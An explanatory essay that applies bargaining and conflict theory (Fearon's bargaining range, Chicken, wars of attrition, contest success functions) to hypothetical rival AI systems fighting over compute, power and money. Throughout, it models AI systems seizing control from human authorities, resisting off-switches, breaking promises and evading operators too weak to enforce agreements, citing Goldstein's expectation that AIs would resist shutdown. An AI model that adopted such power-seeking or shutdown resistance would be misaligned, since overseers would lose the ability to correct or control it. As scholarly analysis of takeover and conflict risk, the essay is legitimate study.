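# Fighting or conceding: bargaining between rival AI systems when one holds a technology that would tip the balance of power

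## Why rivals fight when a settlement would leave both better off

Suppose that two AI systems with conflicting goals dispute a stock of resources, such as data centres, electricity, money and access to factories. Each controls part of the stock and could use more. One system, the holder, has, or will soon have, a technology that would sharply raise its chance of winning a conflict. The other, the rival, can resist, bargain or give way. Nobody has observed a conflict of this kind, so most of what researchers can say about it comes from theory, above all from the bargaining model of war, which political scientists built to explain wars between states. The model treats war as a wasteful way of dividing something that the two sides could have divided by agreement.

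Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies bargaining theory to humans and AI and lists only three requirements. The parties can have different preferences, each can affect what the other gets, and the division between them depends on what each would have if they stopped cooperating. They don't need an inner life, or even to negotiate explicitly. A system "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably acts to bring about the first.

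### The bargaining range

The prize is everything in dispute, and its total value is set at 1. A peaceful settlement gives the holder a share x and the rival 1 − x, and each side values the settlement at its share. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize. The holder wins with probability p and the rival with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, both sides suffer losses from the fighting, such as wrecked hardware or lost time. These losses are h for the holder and r for the rival, in the same units as the prize. Each side's fighting value is what it expects to get from a fight, which is p − h for the holder and 1 − p − r for the rival.

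The holder will accept any settlement that gives it at least p − h. The rival will accept any settlement that leaves it at least 1 − p − r, so it will give up at most p + r. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to a fight if the holder's share is between p − h and p + r, which is called the bargaining range. The range has width h + r, the total loss from fighting, so it contains some settlement whenever fighting causes any loss.

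Suppose the two sides are contesting a prize worth 1, the holder would win a fight with probability p = 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The holder expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, so it accepts any share of at least 0.6. The rival expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it will give up as much as 0.8. Together they expect 0.8 from fighting, because the fight destroys 0.2 of the prize's value. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 would leave each of them 0.1 better off than war.

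Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, derived the range in this form and used it to ask why rivals ever fight. Both sides know beforehand that a war will bring them losses, which they could avoid by agreeing to the result the war would produce. Expecting to gain more than it loses doesn't explain why a side fights, because in the example fighting has a positive value for both sides and a settlement is still better for each.

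The probability that the holder wins, p, does not affect the width of the range. If p rises to 0.85 and the costs stay the same, the range moves to 0.75–0.95 but is still 0.2 wide. In this model, disputes arise when the balance of power differs from the current division of the prize, so a lopsided balance does not cause war by itself. Suppose the two systems each control half of the resources and a new technology has just raised the holder's chance of winning to 0.7. The holder then expects more from fighting (0.6 after costs) than from leaving things as they are (0.5). A transfer of between 0.1 and 0.3 from the rival would remove the holder's reason to attack.

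How much the rival hands over depends on how the two bargain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses, for illustration, a procedure in which one side makes a single offer. If the rival makes the offer, it offers 0.6, the least that the holder will accept, and keeps 0.4, twice its fighting value. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A lower offer would start a fight, a higher one would give away resources unnecessarily, and the holder gains nothing by refusing. If the holder makes the offer instead, it takes 0.8 and leaves the rival 0.2.

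Peace can thus be a poor outcome for the weaker side. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if bargaining failed. A strong opponent can push that fallback below what the weaker party had before the two met.

The costs h and r are measured relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that a side with little to win therefore has a high cost even if it expects little damage. The reverse holds for a side with a great deal to win. Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, the damage humans can do to it shrinks as a fraction of what it can produce. If something similar happened between two AI systems, the range would narrow. With costs of 0.01 each, it runs only from 0.69 to 0.71, and small errors can close it. A holder that puts its chance of winning at 0.72 demands at least 0.71, while a rival that puts the holder's chance at 0.68 gives at most 0.69.

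### Why a deal can still fail

Fearon's answer to his own puzzle has three parts, and later writers have pruned it and added to it.

The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose the holder believes it would win with probability 0.7, while the rival puts its own chance at 0.6. The holder then demands at least 0.6 of the prize and the rival at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon argues that the two cannot solve this by simply telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to misstate its strength or resolve to get a better deal, so neither can take the other's word. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the argument to AI agents and predicts that, as they become more capable, the wish to keep secrets will limit what they tell each other more than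 any shortage of time or bandwidth. A section below covers bluffing and proof of strength.

A commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides know everything. Both may prefer an agreement to fighting, yet fail to reach one because they foresee that one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon describes three forms of the problem. One side may expect to grow weaker and attack while it can. Either side may gain so much from striking first that neither dares to wait. Or the thing in dispute may itself be a source of strength, so that each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The last form looks likely to matter for AI systems, because computing hardware is both a prize and a source of power, like the high ground of the Golan Heights, which is the kind of case Fearon describes. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives the example of a dispute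 between humans and an AI over whether the AI may improve itself, which has no obvious compromise because allowing a limited improvement also allows a limited shift in power.

Fearon's third explanation is that the prize may be indivisible. If only one side can have it, there may be no share to offer the other. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell showed that indivisibility is actually a commitment problem. Suppose the two systems draw lots for the prize, with a 0.7 chance for the holder and 0.3 for the rival. Their expected payoffs are 0.7 and 0.3, against 0.6 and 0.2 from a fight, so both prefer the lottery. But a rival that loses the draw gets nothing if it honours the result and can still expect 0.2 from fighting. Powell compares this with arbitration of a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense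 of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines the same causes for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, and adds miscoordination, in which the two sides fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium even though one exists. In the running example, suppose the holder binds itself to take no less than 0.75 before it learns that the rival has bound itself to give no more than 0.65. The two systems then fight, even though both figures lie inside the bargaining range and either would have been better for both than war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists differing notions of fairness among the sources of such failures, and argues that intelligence does not automatically bring skill at bargaining.

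All of this assumes that each side counts fighting as a loss. Fearon makes one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and Clifton describes a version for AI systems, in which an agent may value the other's loss. If the holder values each unit the rival loses as much as a unit of its own, the 0.1 it loses by fighting cancels against the 0.1 the rival loses, and it will accept nothing below 0.7. If the rival has the same attitude, it will give nothing above 0.7, so 0.7 is the only settlement both would accept. A purely spiteful holder cares only about how little the rival ends up with. Fighting would leave the rival 0.2 on average, so the holder prefers a settlement to fighting only if it leaves the rival less than that, and the rival refuses every such settlement.

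Clifton also describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. He thinks the extreme cases are unlikely. Milder spite is easier to imagine, because training that rewards a system for beating its opponents, regardless of its own score, gives it a reason to harm them.

Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's causes are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in fighting remains partly a matter of chance. The theory can identify what raises the risk of war, but it cannot predict when a war will start.

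### From states to AI systems

The algebra applies unchanged to AI systems because it does not depend on armies or territory. Anarchy, the term in international relations for the absence of any authority able to enforce agreements, also plays the same role. Fearon insists that anarchy alone does not explain war, because if no one prevents a war, no one prevents a settlement either. It matters because no one can make the rivals keep their promises. Two AI systems that companies run under ordinary law do have authorities above them, since operators can switch them off and courts can punish their owners. The model fits such systems only where those authorities are too weak or too slow to act, or do not know what is going on.

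Unlike states, AI systems can be copied, and this could reduce both private information and commitment problems. Clifton suggests that two AGIs might each let the other inspect a copy of itself, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents able to read each other's source code could make their own behaviour depend on it, which gives them ways to commit that humans lack. Running a copy of an AI in a simulation to predict what it will do could serve the same purpose, though *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) adds that an AI with a source of randomness hidden from the simulator can defeat the prediction.

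These possibilities are theoretical. The classical results on programs that read each other assume that each has the other's exact code, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) has only recently extended them to programs that see part of it. The limited experimental evidence is mixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language-model agents in games of this type have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

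Having access to a system's code is also very different from understanding it. Goldstein notes that current AI systems learn their strategies in training and that their designers have little insight into how they work. A rival would presumably face the same difficulty. Clifton worries that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even a system that knows how to make itself transparent may not do so if the work would slow it down in a close race.

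AI systems may also differ from states in what they want. States usually value a share of what they dispute, but an AI might have a goal that leaves no value in coexistence. That description could be applied to two different kinds of system. An insatiable system always wants more, as Mohseni assumes of AI in part of his argument. It can still value a share in proportion to its size, in which case it prefers a guaranteed 0.7 of the resources to a fight worth 0.6. An all-or-nothing system gets no value from 0.7 of the resources, or from any other share, as long as the other system exists, so for it the prize is indivisible. Powell's lottery would still be better than a fight, but a loser that values only total control has a strong incentive to ignore the result. Whether real AI systems will have either kind of goal is conjecture.

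The bargaining model also applies poorly when one side is vastly stronger, which is why Goldstein restricts his analysis to systems of roughly human-level power. As the gap grows, what the stronger party would lose by fighting falls towards zero, and the model applies as little as it does to people who step on anthills. In the notation above, p approaches 1 and h approaches 0, so the least that the holder will accept approaches the whole prize.

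### A technology usable now and one still to come

Writers on AI often call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this as one actor's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Writing about states, they doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, because the state holding it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. A tipping technology can give its holder much less than this, since it only has to raise p sharply once it is usable. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would qualify, even though the rival would still win three fights in ten.

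More depends on timing. If the holder can already use the technology, its chance of winning, p, includes the technology's effect. There is one win probability and one bargaining range, and the two sides have to settle how much the rival gives up. With p = 0.9 and fighting costs of 0.1 for each side, the holder's share in a settlement can range from 0.8 of the prize to all of it. The rival's position is bad, but waiting will not make it worse, and the holder has no future gain in strength that would tempt it to reopen the deal.

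Now suppose the technology is a year away. Today the holder would win a fight with probability 0.4, and both systems would prefer a settlement that gives it a share between 0.3 and 0.5. In a year its chance of winning will be 0.9, and the range of acceptable shares will start at 0.8. No settlement lies in both ranges. A share of 0.4 suits both systems today, but the rival knows that the holder will want at least 0.8 once it can use the technology. The rival may then have a reason to attack now, while its own chance of winning is still 0.6. Powell traces such breakdowns to shifts in power that are large and rapid compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. A later section works out this condition in numbers.

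For this second case, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to states racing for superintelligence, places the risk of war in the period before one state succeeds. The risk can arise even if the technology doesn't work. Patell and Guest argue that governments may be tempted to act first if they merely believe a competitor is close to a decisive advantage. They also argue that the competitor's restraint today may do little to reassure those governments, because it shows how the competitor behaves while others can still constrain it.

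## When the weaker side should concede

Suppose the holder can already use its tipping technology and demands most of the disputed resources. Both systems would prefer many ways of dividing those resources to a fight, but the rival must first decide whether to resist at all. It should concede if what it would keep is worth more to it than the expected outcome of fighting. This is hard to judge because the holder may itself back down, which gives the rival a reason to hold out, and because the rival may not get to keep what the holder promises it.

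### A game of fighting or conceding

In the simplest model, each system chooses to fight or concede without seeing the other's choice. If both fight, each loses 0.3 and the winner takes the whole prize. If only one concedes, it keeps 0.3 and the other gets 0.7. If both concede, they split the prize evenly. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the payoffs when the holder's chance of winning is 0.5 and when it is 0.9.

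| Choices | Holder, rival at p = 0.5 | Holder, rival at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fight | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, −0.2 |
| Holder fights, rival concedes | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Holder concedes, rival fights | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Both concede | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At p = 0.5 this is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each system wants the other to concede, but would rather concede (0.3) than have both fight (0.2). The game has two one-sided equilibria, one in which the holder fights and the rival concedes, and one in which the rival fights and the holder concedes. The payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

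There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side fights with some probability. If the rival fights with probability f, the holder's expected payoff is 0.2f + 0.7(1 − f) from fighting and 0.3f + 0.5(1 − f) from conceding. These are equal when f is 2/3, and the same calculation applies to the rival. War therefore breaks out with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, even though each side knows all the payoffs and would rather concede than fight an opponent who is certain to fight. Each side's expected payoff is about 0.37, less than the 0.5 each would get if both conceded.

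Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as a real case of this kind. He thinks it could plausibly have ended in a global nuclear war so bad that both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender. He thinks even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have avoided it, because greater intelligence does not remove the conflict over who gives way.

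Two systems that can communicate could decide who concedes by tossing a coin in public, giving each an expected payoff of 0.5. The loser would get 0.3 by conceding and only 0.2 by fighting, so unlike the loser of Powell's lottery, it would have no reason to go back on the result. Any visible difference between the two sides could replace the coin. In many animal contests, for example, the owner of a territory fights and the intruder leaves, though the opposite convention would be just as stable.

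At p = 0.9, the holder does better by fighting, whatever the rival does. It gets 0.6 rather than 0.3 if the rival fights, and 0.7 rather than 0.5 if the rival concedes. The rival can work this out, and since it would then get −0.2 by fighting and 0.3 by conceding, it concedes. This is the only equilibrium. In this model, the rival surrenders without a war when the technology works and both sides know about it.

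The game is Chicken only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A lone conceder keeps 0.3, so the holder prefers to fight back when p − 0.3 is more than 0.3, which means p is above 0.6. By the same reasoning, the rival always fights if p is below 0.4. An advantage that moves p from 0.5 to 0.65 is therefore enough to settle who will back down, even though the rival would still win about one fight in three.

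Whether the weaker side should concede depends on the terms as much as the odds. Suppose p is 0.5 and fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by only 0.1. Each side expects 0.4 from a mutual fight, which is more than the 0.3 a lone conceder keeps. This creates a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both sides fight whatever the other does, and each gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both conceded. A much weaker rival can also have reason to fight. If p is 0.9 and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.05, the rival expects 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 from a fight, so it resists a holder that offers it nothing. A holder that wants the rival to surrender has to leave it more than it expects from fighting.

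### Waiting for the other side to give up

In Chicken, each side makes a single choice. Two AI systems might instead keep up a slow contest, for example by repeatedly cutting each other's network connections, until one gives up. Economists call this a war of attrition. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) describes the basic version, in which both sides suffer losses until one quits and leaves the prize to the other.

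Some equilibria again involve no fighting, because one side quits immediately in the belief that the other never will. In the mixed equilibrium both stay in and may quit at any moment. Each side must then be indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer, so what it loses by waiting must equal the value of the prize times the chance that its opponent quits in the meantime. In Levin's example each side loses 1 per unit of time, say a day, while it waits, and the prize is worth 10 to one side and 5 to the other. If the holder is the side that values it at 10, the rival must quit at a rate of 0.1 per day to keep the holder indifferent, and the holder must quit at 0.2 per day to keep the rival indifferent.

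The rival therefore wins two times out of three, although the prize is worth only half as much to it. The contest lasts about 3.3 days on average, and each side's average loss from waiting equals its expected winnings. Only the ratio of the prize's value to the daily loss from waiting matters, so a holder that loses half as much per day as the rival does just as badly. The mixed equilibrium of the fight-or-concede game has the same defect. At p = 0.55, the rival fights with probability 0.8 and the stronger holder with probability 0.57, because each side's probability of fighting must leave the other side indifferent between fighting and conceding.

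Levin calls the result odd and suggests that it may be more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately. A small change to the model supports this. If each side has a 1% chance of being a type that never quits, the game has only one equilibrium. With the values of 10 and 5, his formula then gives a 90% chance that the holder's opponent quits at the start.

The reason is how quickly each side would reveal its type. At the rates above, every holder capable of quitting would have done so by about day 23, and every rival capable of quitting by about day 46. But if such a rival were still fighting after day 23, it would know that the holder would never quit, and would itself quit at once. The two dates must therefore coincide, which happens only if most rivals quit at the start. Most do so even when stubborn types are very rare. If each side has a 0.1% chance of being stubborn, the rival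 quits immediately about 97% of the time.

Myatt (2005) reaches a similar conclusion when each side knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its opponent. The side that others perceive as weaker almost always quits immediately, even when it values the prize more than its opponent does. An AI system could therefore lose a contest of endurance because of its reputation, which gives a holder a reason to appear strong.

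A rival that knows its reserves will run out has even less reason to hold out. Levin points out that, in equilibrium, a side never fights until a known date and then quits for certain. That side would be sure to lose, so it would do better to concede at the start and avoid the losses of fighting.

Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, ask why weaker sides ever fight on when the theory so strongly favours early surrender. They ask because unequal contests seem to be more common than equal ones. In their model, a side can win the war only by winning a series of battles. The model has one kind of equilibrium in which the two sides fight to the end and another in which hostilities cease. It would describe a conflict between AI systems over many separate data centres better than a model of a single test of endurance would. Torges considers a related possibility, that the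 two sides fight a limited war and then return to bargaining. He warns that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could prevent any later bargaining.

### When the holder may not keep its promise

The discussion so far assumes that a side that concedes is certain to keep its share. In practice, it keeps its share only if the side holding the technology lets it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) centers on this problem. In its game, human authorities choose whether to trust an artificial general intelligence or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or seize control. The paper shows that trust and cooperation form an equilibrium when the AI would lose by confrontation. If the AI would gain, the authorities expect an attack and act first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate.

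Trust need not be all or nothing. Let s be the share the holder offers and k the probability that it keeps its promise, and suppose that a broken promise leaves the rival with nothing. Conceding is then worth k × s, and the rival should concede if

k × s ≥ 1 − p − r,

where r is its cost of fighting. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05. If the offer is 0.1, the promise has to be at least 50% reliable. At 40% the concession is worth only 0.04, and the rival does better to fight for its one chance in ten.

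The holder can make up for some distrust by offering more. If its own cost of fighting is also 0.05, it expects 0.85 from a fight and would give away up to 0.15 to avoid one. The rival should accept an offer of 0.15 if the promise is at least one-third reliable. If the promise is less reliable than that, any offer large enough to persuade the rival is more than the holder would be willing to honour. A holder that means to cheat can promise much more, so the rival should not take generous terms as evidence of good faith.

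A stronger technology lowers the rival's fighting value, so the rival needs less assurance to concede, but it may also make the holder less trustworthy. Suppose the holder offers 0.2 and fighting costs the rival 0.05. If the holder's chance of winning, p, is 0.8, the rival concedes only if the promise is at least 75% reliable. At p = 0.9, 25% is enough. But if reliability falls from 80% to 20% as p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the rival switches from conceding, which was worth 0.16 against 0.15 for fighting, to fighting, which is now worth 0.05 against 0.04 for conceding. It does so even though its chance of winning has halved. These reliabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how trust between AI systems varies with their power. If p rises above 0.95, the rival's fighting value becomes negative, and it concedes even if it expects the holder to break the promise.

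The technology makes the holder's promise less reliable because the likelier the holder is to win a war, the less it stands to lose by breaking its word. If the rival keeps its arms and a share of 0.2, the holder has 0.8 under the agreement. When its chance of winning, p, is 0.8 and fighting would lose it 0.05, the holder would expect only 0.75 from breaking the agreement and fighting, so it has a selfish reason to keep its promise. When p is 0.9, it would expect 0.85 and no longer has that reason.

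A holder may also fail to keep a sincere promise. Patell and Guest discuss a state whose AI systems would by default let it easily trample other countries. The state could write respect for their sovereignty into the specification for how its AI systems should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and researchers have yet to solve the technical problems of showing another country that an AI system complies. Extending this to AI systems as holders is conjecture, but a holder that expects to retrain or replace itself would have the same difficulty making promises on behalf of its successors.

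Some rivals might refuse even a perfectly reliable offer that is better than fighting. Torges suggests that an AI system may be committed to rejecting terms it considers unfair, since an agent that accepts anything is easy to exploit. Its developers could build in such a commitment, or the system could acquire one by imitating people. Human standards of fairness vary considerably. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Average offers by Western university students usually lay between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A rival that insisted on even 25% would end up fighting a holder that would rather fight than give more than 15%. If the rival insisted on 15% and the holder knew this, the rival would get a better deal than one willing to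 accept 5%.

### Conceding resources or giving up arms

The rival's risk depends heavily on whether it gives up only data centres and money or also the defences it would need to fight later. In the earlier example, p = 0.9, each side loses 0.05 by fighting, and the rival is promised a share of 0.1. While the rival is still armed, the holder gets 0.9 by honouring the agreement and 0.85 by breaking it. Once the rival disarms, it depends on the holder's promise but cannot punish the holder for breaking it. The holder can then take the remaining 0.1 without a fight, so breaking the agreement gets it 1.

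The rival can avoid this without keeping all of its strength. Suppose it hands over enough resources to lower its chance of winning from 10% to 8%. The holder would now expect 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 from breaking the agreement, which is still less than 0.9. The holder gains by cheating only if the rival's chance falls below 5%. A partial concession also limits the damage if the holder cheats anyway, perhaps because it overestimates its strength. The rival could still fight and expect 0.03, so it needs only about a 29% chance that the holder will keep its promise, compared with 50% if a broken promise would leave it with nothing.

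A holder may still insist on full surrender, because a rival that keeps its arms could recover, find a defence against the new technology or look for allies. One way to disarm an AI system would be to give its opponent a switch that can turn it off. Goldstein argues that a bargain over an off-switch is also a bargain over power. He expects AI systems to resist such a switch because a system that others can turn off cannot be sure of pursuing its goals. His argument concerns humans holding the switch, but it is stronger when the switch belongs to an opponent whose goals directly conflict with the system's own.

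After a partial concession, the holder may keep asking for more. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect. A shoreline is an obvious place for an army to stop, whereas a line halfway across an island invites further movement. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would lack such limits because they have no equivalent cities, civilians or territory. Two AI systems would have more in common, since both depend on chips and electricity. They might be able to agree on a boundary between power grids, for instance, but no one knows whether they would find it obvious.

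In Goldstein's model, if a conflict starts and neither side surrenders, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both try to disable the other completely. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Before resisting, the rival has to judge whether the conflict would stay limited or put everything it has at risk.

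### What surrender is worth to a single-minded maximiser

The argument so far holds only if the weaker system has something to gain from living with a small share. Some people who discuss AI risk deny that this is true of systems that pursue a single goal without limit. Their usual example is a system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only pencils. Any material made into pencils is lost to paperclips, so, on this view, the winner will use everything, the loser will achieve none of its goal, and even a desperate attack is better for the weaker system than surrender.

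Rival AI systems with conflicting goals can both do better by settling than by fighting. A paperclip maximiser always wants more, but if its output is proportional to what it controls, a secure share of 0.1 is worth twice as much to it as a fight with an expected value of 0.05. The pencil maximiser also gains if the agreement leaves it with 0.9, since it expects only 0.85 from fighting. The two disagree completely about how to use each unit of material, but they can still divide the units. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the same assumption about states when it suggests a settlement roughly in proportion to military strength. The systems could also adopt a merged goal, which a later section examines.

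Dividing resources works less well if the rival's goal rewards larger shares more than proportionally. Suppose the rival values resources at the square of the share it controls, so a share of 0.1 is worth only 0.01. If it has a 10% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 5% of the prize, fighting is worth 0.1 × 0.95², or about 0.09, so it rejects the share. It would still prefer a lottery with a 10% chance of everything to fighting, because the lottery is worth 0.1. If another maximiser's value is instead the square root of its share, a secure 0.1 is worth about 0.32 and the fight just under 0.10, so it has a strong reason to accept the offer that the first rejects.

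The lottery is also the standard answer when the two systems want something they can't share, such as sole control of all resources. Both would do better with a lottery than by fighting, but it would work only if they had some way to stop the loser from fighting afterwards.

The claim about mortal enemies is better supported when it concerns trust. A pencil maximiser could always make more pencils from the 0.1 that it leaves to a disarmed rival, so it would take that share unless doing so would lose it more pencils than it gained. A holder with a goal that it could fully satisfy might leave the share alone out of indifference. If the rival expects a maximiser to break its word, k is close to zero and surrender is worth almost nothing. That conclusion depends on a lack of enforcement as well as on the conflict between the goals.

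A rival in this position may also be harder to deter than the earlier formula implies. That formula subtracts war losses from the rival's chance of winning, so fighting has a negative value once that chance falls below 5%. But a system that expects to lose everything by surrendering would lose its hardware either way, so damage to that hardware gives it no reason to give in. Goldstein's version of the bargaining model suits this case better because it measures war losses as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If the rival has a 1% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, the expected value of fighting is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 of the prize. Surrender would leave it with nothing, so the rival still does better by fighting.

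On the same figures, a small offer could change the rival's mind. An offer of 0.1 is worth more than fighting if the rival thinks the holder is more than 8% likely to honour it. The holder could offer twice as much and still keep 0.8, slightly more than the 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79 it expects from a war.

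## How specialisation in key technologies changes the payoffs

So far, the holder's chance of winning, p, has been a number chosen for each example. In a real conflict, it would depend on how much each side put into fighting and how good its technology was. Two AI systems may also be good at different things. If one leads in cyberattack and the other in chip design, the lead in chip design may not help in battle, but it affects what both sides would lose by fighting.

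### How effort and technology set the odds

Economists who study conflict calculate p with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into a win probability. Effort here means the resources a side commits to fighting, such as computing time or electricity. The most common version depends on the ratio of the two efforts. If the holder's technology makes each unit of its effort m times as effective as a unit of the rival's, then

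p = (m × holder's effort) / (m × holder's effort + rival's effort).

With m = 9 and equal efforts, the holder's chance of winning, p, is 0.9. If the rival triples its effort, p falls to 0.75, and the rival needs nine times the holder's effort to get an even chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe an equivalent formula that weights the two sides' efforts, here by 0.9 and 0.1. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, interpret a higher weight as superior military technology or some other built-in advantage, such as favourable geography. The value of 9 is only illustrative. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas when they wrote, even for ordinary wars.

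Technology can also change how decisive a difference in effort is. Economists represent this by raising both efforts to a power, d. Suppose the holder has no multiplier but commits twice as much effort as the rival. The holder then wins with probability 0.67 if d is 1 and 0.89 if d is 3. A higher d also makes it easier for the rival to make up for a worse weapon with extra effort. Against a multiplier of 9, the rival needs nine times the holder's effort for an even chance when d is 1, but only three times when d is 2.

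Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the ratio form with one in which only the difference between the efforts matters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[b × (rival's effort − holder's effort)]),

where b sets how much each extra unit of effort counts. If b is 0.04 and the holder commits 100 units against the rival's 50, p is 0.88. It is still 0.88 if they commit 1,050 and 1,000. In the ratio form, with no technological advantage, p would be 0.67 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

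Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form suits clashes on a uniform battlefield, where both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay effective. He suggests the difference form for conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and the victor may get tired or distracted. A conflict with an AI system that could hide copies of itself on machines its opponent could not find seems to fit the difference form better, though applying this distinction to AI is conjecture.

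Whether surrender can be an equilibrium depends on the choice of formula. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose if its opponent commits anything at all. Peace without any arms is therefore not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 with the smallest effort. One-sided submission is not an equilibrium either. If the rival committed nothing, the holder would cut its own effort almost to zero, and the rival could then gain a good chance of winning with very little effort.

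In the difference form, both outcomes are possible. Hirshleifer gives an example with b = 0.04 in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort and the other commits none. The side that submits still keeps about 7% of the prize, and it would do worse by joining the contest. His explanation is that a victor must spend resources to find and extract all the spoils, even when nobody resists. A conceding rival might therefore keep something even if it did not trust the holder's promises.

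Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have applied a simpler contest success function to rival AI systems, in which the time each side needs to attack or defend determines the outcome with certainty. Their model, covered in a later section, converts computing power, material resources and intelligence into time, so better weapons and factories matter only through their effect on speed.

### Fighting takes resources away from production

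In the simplest model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two sides compete for a fixed prize, and neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses. If their technologies are equal and d is 1, each side commits effort worth a quarter of the prize, so the contest uses up half the prize's value.

In this model, a large advantage in weapons makes both sides arm less. If the holder has a multiplier of 9, each side's effort falls to 0.09 of the prize. The holder's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, and the rival's is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. The rival could lower p, the holder's chance of winning, from 0.9 to 0.75 by tripling its own effort to 0.27. It doesn't, because that would add 0.15 to its expected winnings but 0.18 to its effort.

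The rival behaves differently when the two sides fight over what they produce. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, each side divides its resources between fighting and production, and the winner takes everything both have produced. Suppose the holder has 140 units of resources and the rival has 60, and they are equally good at both activities. In equilibrium, each commits 50 units to fighting, which is 36% of the holder's resources and 83% of the rival's. Together they produce 100 units, half of what they could have, and each has an even chance of taking it all.

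Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The rival in the example gains more by fighting for the holder's large output than by adding to its own small one. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough. With d = 5, the rival would commit all 60 of its units and the holder about 76. The holder would then win with probability 0.76, more than its 70% share of the original resources.

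The same incentive can offset part of a technological lead. Suppose each side has 100 units, d is 1 and the holder has a multiplier of 9. The holder commits 25 units to fighting and the rival commits 75, so p is 0.75 instead of 0.9. In the fixed-prize model, the rival bore the full burden of any extra effort. Here, extra effort reduces the rival's output, but the rival gives up little because it will probably lose that output anyway.

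Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that, other things being equal, the side whose resources are more productive has less power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose two AI systems have 100 units of resources each and equally good weapons, but one produces four units of output from each unit of resources and the other produces one. If each could keep what it made, they would have 400 and 100 units of output. When the winner takes everything, the more productive system commits about 42 units of resources to fighting and the less productive one about 83. The less productive system wins two times out of three, so it expects 167 units of output, compared with 83 for its opponent.

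Opportunity cost explains this. The more productive system gives up four units of output for every unit it moves into fighting, while its opponent gives up only one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of history, when kings, knights and warriors lived better than the people who produced the food.

Skaperdas and Vaidya call the result a tendency, and it may be a weak one for AI systems. The result assumes that skill at production brings no skill at fighting. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article about states and narrow AI systems, likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a weapon. If the technology that made one system four times as productive also made its fighting effort four times as effective, that system's chance of winning in the example would rise from 0.33 to about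 0.55. Wealth also matters more than these examples suggest if the two sides are risk-averse or if their products are worth more in combination.

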